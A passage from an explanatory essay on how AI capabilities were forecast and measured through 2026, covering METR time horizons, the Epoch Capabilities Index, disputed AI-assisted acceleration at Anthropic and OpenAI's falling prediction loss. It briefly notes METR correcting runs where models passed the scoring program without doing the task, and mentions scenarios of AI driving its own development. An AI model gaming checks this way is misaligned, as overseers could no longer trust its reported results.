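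The ranking of the groups may not last. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median superforecaster said 2028, two years earlier than the median expert, and the public said 2037.

Forecasts for 2025 had been much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* (2026) analysed a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of that year was 40%, against an actual score of 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the median was about 20 points too low. The FrontierMath result is evidence that the jump could be predicted. The survey's median respondent expected 40% by the end of 2025, while Todd, who was bolder than most of his panel, expected 32% by the end of 2026.

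### A scenario that ran ahead of events

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might take over its own development and become superhuman during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year for superhuman AI, though their median estimates were later. Unlike most forecasts in this record, the scenario has mostly predicted faster progress than has occurred.

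In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated how fast the world was moving relative to the scenario for each measurable prediction. If the scenario put a change ten months away and it took 15, the pace would be about 67%. Their overall estimate was roughly 65%, which a preliminary update in July raised to about 75%.

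Results varied widely between the predictions behind the average. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction. The time horizon grew either on schedule or a third too slowly. The published graph contained an error, so the result depends on whether one uses the graph or the model behind it. Counting every prediction equally, instead of grouping them by subject, raises the February figure from about 65% to 75% or more.

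In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had also dropped some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the higher figure does not by itself mean that AI progress had sped up. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI. They also found no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which the scenario had predicted would happen by then.

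METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution alone multiplied the pace by 1.7, which put this part of their scenario five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had given that much acceleration a chance below 4%. They had spent years on the question, and many critics thought them far too bold, but they had been too cautious about how much AI would speed up AI research, the process at the center of their scenario.

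### A forecast overtaken in a month

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 and the same chance of more than about 40. At the time, the best model could manage tasks of about five hours, and extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours for the end of the year.

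In February 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her forecast for the end of the year already looked much too low. She now guessed more than 100 hours by December.

Twelve hours is half of 24, so the January forecast had not strictly failed. The measurement was also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. Only 19 would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time but only four reliably. Cotra doubted that METR could build enough harder tasks to keep measuring through the year, so her new forecast may be impossible to score.

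Bolder guesses about time horizons have also been too high. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) recalled in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had thought AI might reach eight-hour tasks by then. He wrote that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but much slower than that guess implied.

### What a missed forecast measures

Forecasters can underestimate progress on a benchmark by assuming that early gains will continue in a straight line. If a model's odds of solving a typical problem double every three months and its score starts at 2%, the score will be about 4% after three months. Someone who expects two more points each quarter will forecast 12% after 15 months, but the score will be almost 40%, and a year later it will be about 91%, with the odds still doubling at the same rate. Todd lists among his own errors not fully appreciating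 that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

Near the top of the scale, the distortion reverses, and the gap in percentage points understates how far off a forecast was. Todd forecast 97% on FrontierMath for 2030. The score reached 94% in 2026, only three points lower but more than three years earlier.

The choice of questions also affects the size and direction of the errors, because researchers build benchmarks from tasks that current systems fail, and a record score cannot fall. When the record on MATH was 6.9%, a forecast close to that score could be too high by at most seven points but too low by more than eighty. Many of the misses also share a cause. The same models did better at both mathematics and programming, so a forecaster who misjudged those models would miss on both, and the two misses are weaker evidence than two independent ones.

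Todd attributes much of his error to not knowing, in early 2025, whether the faster progress of 2024 would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend held. His errors therefore reflect both the acceleration and his caution about whether it would continue.

AI improved faster than most informed people expected, and bad forecasting doesn't fully explain the gap. Paid specialists, hobbyists, researchers and the public mostly underestimated AI's abilities, but the 2022 tournament shows that forecasters can be far too optimistic about other technologies.

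### Who saw it coming

Forecasting contests can show that people thought an ability unlikely, but not that it was unimaginable, because somebody had to imagine it to write the question. Not everyone did think such abilities unlikely. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* during a weekend workshop. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, judges that its technical predictions held up: text predictors would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves as they reasoned, then act as agents. Most of its political and cultural predictions failed. For example, AI propaganda did not surge as much as Kokotajlo had feared.

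Fewer people predicted the wave of mathematical results. Todd, who had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who did predict it, in July 2025. Marcus called that prediction "pure fantasy".

"Unimaginable" is therefore wrong even for the mathematics, though "very unlikely so soon" is a fair description of what most people believed.

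## Trends measured across generations of models

To measure the field's speed directly, researchers need to put models from different years on one scale. A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough, because a test that is too hard for one generation of models is often too easy two generations later. Two scales are designed to avoid this problem. The time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many short-lived benchmarks into one score. Models improved faster on both scales after late 2024 than before. Whether progress sped up again in 2026, and why, is disputed.

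### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to work as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, an average that is less affected by one very slow person than the ordinary mean is.

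METR then runs each model six times on every task and scores the results with a program, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Reviewers look for runs in which the model satisfied the program without doing the task, and correct those scores.

The last step is to fit a curve for each model. Tasks that take people longer are usually harder for models too, so the success rate falls as the human time rises. METR uses a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, with the logarithm of human time as its input. One way to write it is:

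P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, P(t) is the model's chance of success, and k sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P(t) is one half for any k, so h is the 50% time horizon.

Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of h = 4 hours, and k = 1. Its chance of success is one in three on an eight-hour task, two in three on a two-hour task and 80% on a one-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

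A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person four hours. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks, and a model's chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and was inconsistent on the rest. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task.

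The human times also come from people new to the project. Someone who already knows the code would finish sooner. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer.

### From doubling times to yearly growth

Plotted on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates, the best horizons lie close to a straight line, which means that they double at regular intervals. If the doubling time is d days, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) in a year. Small differences in d matter a good deal:

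| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, as first announced | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Same trend, more exactly | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023, old set of tasks | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023, new set of tasks | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024, old set of tasks | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024, new set of tasks | 89 days | 17 times |

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228. The new set made recent progress look faster, although the models were the same. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the line between them became steeper. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day doubling time, or growth of roughly five to 11 times a year.

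The February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was so uncertain because too few tasks in the set were still hard enough to measure it. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, and the other lengths are estimates.

In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports its main results in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*: the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon at the end of 2026 falls between Cotra's January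 forecast and her much higher later guess.

The best current estimate is that models' time horizons grow tenfold a year, and that estimate has held up for some time. *METR Time Horizons*, written when the time horizons of recent models were doubling about every 3.5 months, included a projection in which growth slowed again to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026. As of the November figures, that slowdown had not happened.

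METR's estimates of how long tasks take people may be wrong, but such errors affect the doubling time less than the horizons themselves. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR believes, every model's horizon is also twice as long, and the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the human times treated as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks look shorter than they should, which could change the doubling time.

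A subtler problem is that multiplying the human time for a task by a given factor may not always make it harder for a model by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. Extending a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

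GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had one of about an hour. Models crossed the easy stretch between those two releases, which must have made growth since 2023 look faster. By late November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 320 minutes, a doubling about every 113 days since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The easy stretch can't explain that later growth, which was all on the harder side. The doubling time is rough because it rests on only two models, both with wide intervals, but it doesn't suggest that growth slowed after the easy stretch.

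### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, builds its index from scores on many benchmarks. It can't simply average them, since few models have taken all the tests and the tests differ in difficulty. Exam boards have the same problem when pupils sit different papers, and Epoch's solution resembles theirs. It gives each model an ability θ, and each benchmark a difficulty b and a slope a, which says how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. The expected score is:

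score = σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 140 and slope 0.1, a model with ability 130 should score 27%, one with ability 150 should score 73%, and one with ability 170 should score 95%. Models with higher abilities would all score close to 100%, so the benchmark would barely distinguish them. A second benchmark with difficulty 170 would distinguish them better, and Epoch can estimate the gap between the two difficulties from the scores of models that have taken both tests. A chain of such overlaps lets Epoch compare two models that have no test in common.

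The ECI scale is a convention, which Epoch fixes by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Unlike hours, which mean something outside METR's tests, ECI points are not a natural unit, and a 10% higher score doesn't mean a model is 10% better at anything. Under the ECI formula, a fixed gain in points multiplies the odds of a correct answer on any one benchmark by a fixed factor. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, ten points multiply the odds by about 2.7. The factor changes with the slope, and the benchmarks that separate models near 160 are not the ones that separated models near 130.

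With that caution, the index shows that reasoning models brought both a jump in scores and faster progress. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the ten non-reasoning models that set a record on release, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and another to the 13 reasoning models that did so from September 2024 onwards. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. In September 2024 the second line was already nearly five points above the first, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate.

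### A test for acceleration

People can find a bend in almost any chart if they look long enough. In April 2026, before fitting those lines, Epoch AI ran a stricter test, which *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes in detail.

Epoch fitted eight candidate curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML, a test in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems. The slowest-growing curve was a single straight line. Others bent upwards gently or steeply, and the most extreme, a hyperbola, reached infinity on a definite date. One candidate used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models.

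A flexible curve always fits past data at least as well as a simpler curve that is a special case of it, so Epoch compared the curves by how well they predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the early part of the record, measured the curve's error over the following six months, then added one more data point and repeated this to the end of the record. It also checked whether dropping a few data points would change which curve predicted best.

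A single straight line was not the best predictor on three of the four measures. Across those three, the best predictor was the pair of lines, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures. The test is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence that it did so in one step and then settled at a new constant rate. A gradual speed-up would lead to a very different forecast.

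On WeirdML, a single line fit the data best. Epoch suggests this is because the test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. But the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so an acceleration could have gone undetected.

The other three measures lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where companies have openly said they want to improve. Answers in these fields are easy to check, which suits both benchmark makers and reinforcement learning. The measured acceleration is therefore strongest where this new training method works best, and Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

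The test also doesn't show which feature of reasoning models mattered, because over the same few months companies began to use much more reinforcement learning, let models write out their reasoning, and used more computing power on each answer.

### The dispute over a second speed-up

Public ECI scores up to September 2026 show little sign that progress accelerated again. Claude Fable 5, the last model to set a record in Epoch's data, scored 162.5 in June, when the trend line for reasoning models was at 162.0. No model released in the next two months beat that score.

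The evidence for a second speed-up comes mainly from inside one company, Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The earlier period includes Anthropic's first reasoning models, so the new speed-up comes on top of at least part of the one that Epoch found.

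The figure depends on the method, and other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR says it would not be surprised by a true value near 1.3 or near 3. The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

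In spring 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, the first of a new and larger family of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, argues that evidence from unreleased internal models rules out the view that progress took a single step up at that point and otherwise went on as before. Mowshowitz grants that this was a valid reading of the public data.

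In Epoch's public scores, the size of Anthropic's acceleration depends heavily on that one family. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's models gained about 13 points a year. From then to Claude Opus 4.8 in late May 2026, they gained about 16 a year, or 1.3 times as much. If the period ends instead with Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model released 12 days later, the rate is about 22 points a year, or 1.7 times the 13-point rate. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with unreleased models included and found that a jump at Mythos fits well if the slope afterwards is also 1.63 times steeper, but that a jump alone does not fit. So Anthropic's progress probably did undergo a lasting acceleration, though perhaps a smaller one than the headline factor of two.

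The cause of the acceleration is much less certain. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, and guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. Outsiders can't check that guess. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it.

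METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, and Anthropic had given a different explanation for Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes a statement in which the company said it had interviewed the people responsible and attributed the gains it could identify to "human research, not AI assistance". Anthropic did not publish the details. The two accounts can both be true, since METR's 80% refers to the acceleration now under way and Mythos Preview came out some months earlier. But the jump falls within the period over which METR measured its 1.9, so AI assistance can't account for all of that figure.

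The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation, in which the apparent second acceleration of the field is Anthropic going through a change that OpenAI had gone through earlier. Each company's models show one break in their trend, at different dates, and each break could mark the point at which that company's reinforcement learning took off.

A combined trend can accelerate even when none of its parts does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives an example from AI companies' revenues. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, the total's growth rose from 3.2 times in 2024 to 4.7 times in 2025, and to an annual rate of eight times in early 2026. This did not require either company to grow faster than before.

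Epoch's scores are compatible with nostalgebraist's account of OpenAI. From o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.2 a year later, the company's models gained about 11 points. In the next seven months, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, they gained about 8, a rate of 13 to 14 a year. Uncertainty in the individual scores could explain the difference. But the loss of OpenAI's base models, which have had no reinforcement learning, has fallen much faster since early 2026.

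Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI was writing most of its production code (covered by Decrypt in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). If AI assistance were enough to double a company's pace, we would expect some effect at Google DeepMind too. But Anthropic may have better models, or may use them in parts of research that matter more than writing code.

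The two explanations should become easier to tell apart with time. A company that has just taken up reinforcement learning can increase its use very quickly, but only until it takes up a large part of the computing budget, after which the gains should slow. Gains from AI assistance could instead compound, because better models would speed up work on the next ones. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extrapolates the second possibility and gets superintelligence within a year, though she calls the extrapolation naive and had not seen the unredacted report either. One year of data from one company isn't yet enough to tell whether the rate has only doubled or will keep rising.

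### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

All these trends come from tasks with clear instructions and definite criteria for success. METR calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real work. Models scored substantially lower when people judged their output as a whole, and some code that passed every automatic test was not good enough to use.

The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff scored the designs and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models marked philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The same generation of models can do a week of programming, so the horizon in one kind of work is a poor guide to the horizon in another.

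Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the difference is enormous even within AI research. OpenAI and Google have published how often their models succeed at tasks that their own employees give them. Naam compares these results with an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours, which he reconstructs for the best models on 1 September from their ECI scores. He finds that this horizon is 133 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times as long as Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes and nine minutes.

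Part of that gap comes from how the comparison was made. METR did not measure the 26.7 hours, which lie beyond the range where its older tasks were reliable. Some real requests are also impossible, because the instructions are wrong or the idea doesn't work. If a quarter of requests at every length were impossible, no model could reach an 80% success rate at any length, and its 80% horizon would be zero however capable it was. METR's quality checks remove most such cases from its tasks. Even so, it is hard to see how these objections could explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

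A short horizon can still grow quickly. METR found that horizons in other kinds of work differed greatly in length but grew at similar exponential rates. If ordinary research work follows the same pattern, a 12-minute horizon will reach two hours in about a year. Naam denies that it does, and points out that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. If that slower growth continued, it would be a serious objection to the trends, but the evidence so far covers only a few months at one company.

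## Prediction loss, and why it has been falling

Time horizons and the ECI both depend on the choice of tasks. Calculating the loss on held-out text requires no tasks, pass mark or human grader, though it measures only pretraining and the choice of text still matters. For years this loss has followed simple formulas far more closely than any benchmark score has, so the sudden drop in OpenAI's loss in 2026 needs an explanation.

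### The scaling law of 2022

Weng (2026) counts scaling laws among the most important empirical findings in deep learning in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*. Loss falls predictably as developers increase a model's size, training data and training compute. It follows a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Developers can therefore use the losses of small models to predict those of large ones. In one test, researchers predicted the loss of a model with 6.9 billion parameters from experiments that used a 300th of the computing power.

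The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* in 2022:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word with certainty. A/N^a is the added loss from having a finite network, and B/D^b is the added loss from having finite text. The exponents a and b set how quickly these added losses shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

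Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so ten times the compute, split evenly, allows about 3.16 times as many parameters (N) and 3.16 times as many tokens (D). The table starts from Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their results, and applies that increase twice.

| Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
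| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.865 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by about 0.07, the second by about 0.05, and each later one by less than the one before.

The balance between N and D matters too. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Its training took slightly less compute than Chinchilla's. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and beat Gopher on most tests, and developers took this as proof that their networks had been too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

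The constants have not held up as well as the general form. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the data points from a graph in the DeepMind paper and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. They also found that the original error margins were far too narrow for the number of models DeepMind had trained. With the new constants, the formula gives Chinchilla almost the same loss, but a tenfold increase in compute lowers it by only about 0.05, and a second tenfold increase by a little over 0.03. Much of the difference comes from the higher floor, which leaves Chinchilla only about 0.15 above it instead of 0.25. Two fits to nearly the same data can therefore give similar losses for existing models, while their estimates of how much further loss can fall differ by a third or more.

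The formula also helps describe how fast a single system learns. With the original exponent, doubling the amount of text reduces the data penalty by about 18%, and halving the penalty takes about 12 times as much text.

### OpenAI's record

In November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's losses for 13 models, measured on the same held-out code from the company's own software. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the best models of 2026 are below 0.8. Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 to 2.5 and then to less than 2.2. These losses are much lower than Chinchilla's 1.94 partly because code is more repetitive than ordinary text. The models also divide text into tokens differently, so their losses are not comparable with Chinchilla's.

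Cotra and Denain fitted these losses with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss falls by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards. The total fall is about 0.07 over the first period, which lasts a little over three years, and about 0.12 over the second, which lasts nine months. They left out an unreleased internal model, whose loss is lower still.

The "seven times faster" figure from this fit depends heavily on the slow trend before the break. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5, from 2022, and GPT-4, from March 2023, which is as much as the first line falls over its whole length. As Mowshowitz points out, it then barely moved for almost three years, until GPT-5.3 in early 2026. The recent fall is fast in itself, but a good part of the ratio reflects how little OpenAI's base models improved during those three years.

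A steady scaling law would not produce such a curve. If training compute grows by the same factor every year, the two penalties shrink by fixed percentages, so the loss falls by less each year. The curve should flatten, but OpenAI's steepened. Lowering Chinchilla's loss by 0.12 would take about a hundred times the compute under the original constants. The constants for OpenAI's code would be different, but compute ordinarily grows by far less than a hundredfold in a year.

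But the law relates loss to parameters and tokens, not to time. A company can keep parameters and tokens constant for two years and then increase them quickly. The law also assumes that the training method and data quality stay the same. A break in the curve is compatible with the law if any of these four changed in late 2025.

### What happened in early 2026

The most ordinary explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining and caught up. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that this should be the default hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out. According to gw, it is common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. If so, the company had more computing power than its pretraining runs were using, and could have made several large increases in their scale in quick succession once it fixed the problem. Outsiders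 usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI could have completed more than one between spring and autumn.

GPT-4.5 supports this account. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as an unusually large model, and Mowshowitz notes that its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, released more than a year later. OpenAI could therefore reach about that loss a year before the break if it paid for a big enough network. A line through the lowest loss achieved by each date, instead of through all the models, would start falling earlier and bend less sharply.

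gw also thinks that OpenAI released a backlog of improved methods all at once. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. If a laboratory finds one improvement a month but starts a major training run only every two years, its researchers make steady progress and its published losses move in jumps. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe the same mechanism when they consider what would happen if companies agreed to stop lowering their loss for a while. Unused improvements would pile up, and a company that later broke the agreement could catch up very quickly.

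A more consequential possibility is that AI did much of the research. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance explains about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, which makes this plausible for OpenAI as well. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration there over the next year. Anthropic had also reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa argues in the organisation's *Notes* that, on standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

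This explanation doesn't fit the timing of the start of the drop well. If a model released in February or March 2026 took three to four months to train, its developers had settled most of the method by the end of 2025, so they could only have had help from 2025's AI systems. METR thinks that even at Anthropic, other factors mattered more in late 2025 than they do now. AI assistance could explain more of the later part of the fall. Pachocki himself seems to expect the biggest effect in the future. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), he thinks a burst of advances in training algorithms, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027.

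The drop could also come partly from the measurement. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact, and Mowshowitz doubts it but considers it possible. There are at least three ways it could happen:

- OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the graph may not correct for this.
- OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of held-out text is small.
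- Recent models may have trained on more code, which would help them on a test made of code more than on other text.

An uncorrected tokenizer change would distort only the early part of the record. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, an equally good model's loss per token rises from 0.91 to about 0.96, which would hide an improvement of 0.05 between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That could make the plateau look flatter than it was and the break sharper, but it couldn't cause the recent drop, in models released two years later, unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

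Small samples are also less of a problem here than in an opinion poll, because every model is tested on the same text, so a hard passage raises all their losses together. A small sample could still mislead if it happened to suit the newer models in particular.

The worry that loss has fallen only on code is easier to check with models that anyone can download. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the losses of such models on code, web pages and a mixture of other text, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses correlated strongly. This makes it less likely that the drop in OpenAI's models is confined to code, though it doesn't prove that their losses correlate in the same way.

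Raschka would like to see OpenAI's graph replotted with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. That would largely show why the loss has fallen. If the 2026 models lie further along the same curve as the older ones, OpenAI lowered the loss just by using more computing power. If they lie well below the old curve, better methods or better data lowered it, and the remaining question is how much AI contributed to those improvements.

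Without it, delayed scaling and a backlog of improvements look like the best explanation for the start of the drop. They fit the timing, GPT-4.5's low loss and the long plateau, without assuming anything new. If this explanation is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI's training runs are as large as its computing power allows, because it will have finished catching up. If loss keeps falling at 0.15 a year through 2027, that explanation will look doubtful and AI-assisted research will look much more likely. The unreleased model shows only that the fall had not stopped by November.

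### What loss leaves out

Pachocki published the record to propose that developers agree on limits to their models' loss, and not cross a limit until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 study that made scaling laws widely known. He replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) with Anthropic's own curve, which also falls over time. The levels of the two curves can't be compared directly, so for now only their direction is useful.

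Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to using it as a limit, because it does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. A company that had reached the limit would therefore have a reason to do more reinforcement learning.

Models with similar prediction loss can differ widely in capability. Lorica reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI lists o3 at 147 on the ECI, with an interval from about 145 to 148.5, so the exact gap depends on the version of the index. At the rate earlier non-reasoning models improved, even a 20-point gain would take more than three years, but o3 came out less than a year after GPT-4o.

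Ivanov estimated how fast reasoning models improve when the loss of their base models stays the same. He used 19 models with publicly available parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss, corrected for the tokenizer. At constant loss, the estimated gain was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so the gain at constant loss was about 52% of that pace.

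That 52% covers everything that improved over those 18 months except loss, including better reinforcement learning and any tuning towards the benchmarks in the index. Ivanov isn't sure the result carries over to the leading closed models. For OpenAI, the share must have been close to 100% during the long plateau and lower since.

Loss can also change when ability doesn't. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. If a Z appears in the test, the model gives the correct token a probability of zero and its loss is infinite, although it may be as capable as any other model. An auditor would notice this trick at once, but would find it harder to judge a company that changed its tokenizer in some odd way or switched its models from pure next-token prediction to a different training objective.

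The formula can predict that a planned model will reach a loss of 0.75, but not whether a model at that loss can find a security flaw or prove a theorem. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, on the OpenAI graph: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

Researchers can partly predict benchmark performance without using loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters and found that a simple power law links the training budget directly to the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks. It extrapolated better than earlier methods. But the method requires a benchmark and models that already score on it, so it could not have been used in 2022 to predict when a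 model would settle a conjecture that no model had made progress on. A smooth average over many questions can also hide sudden gains on particular skills.

### Compute, data and algorithms

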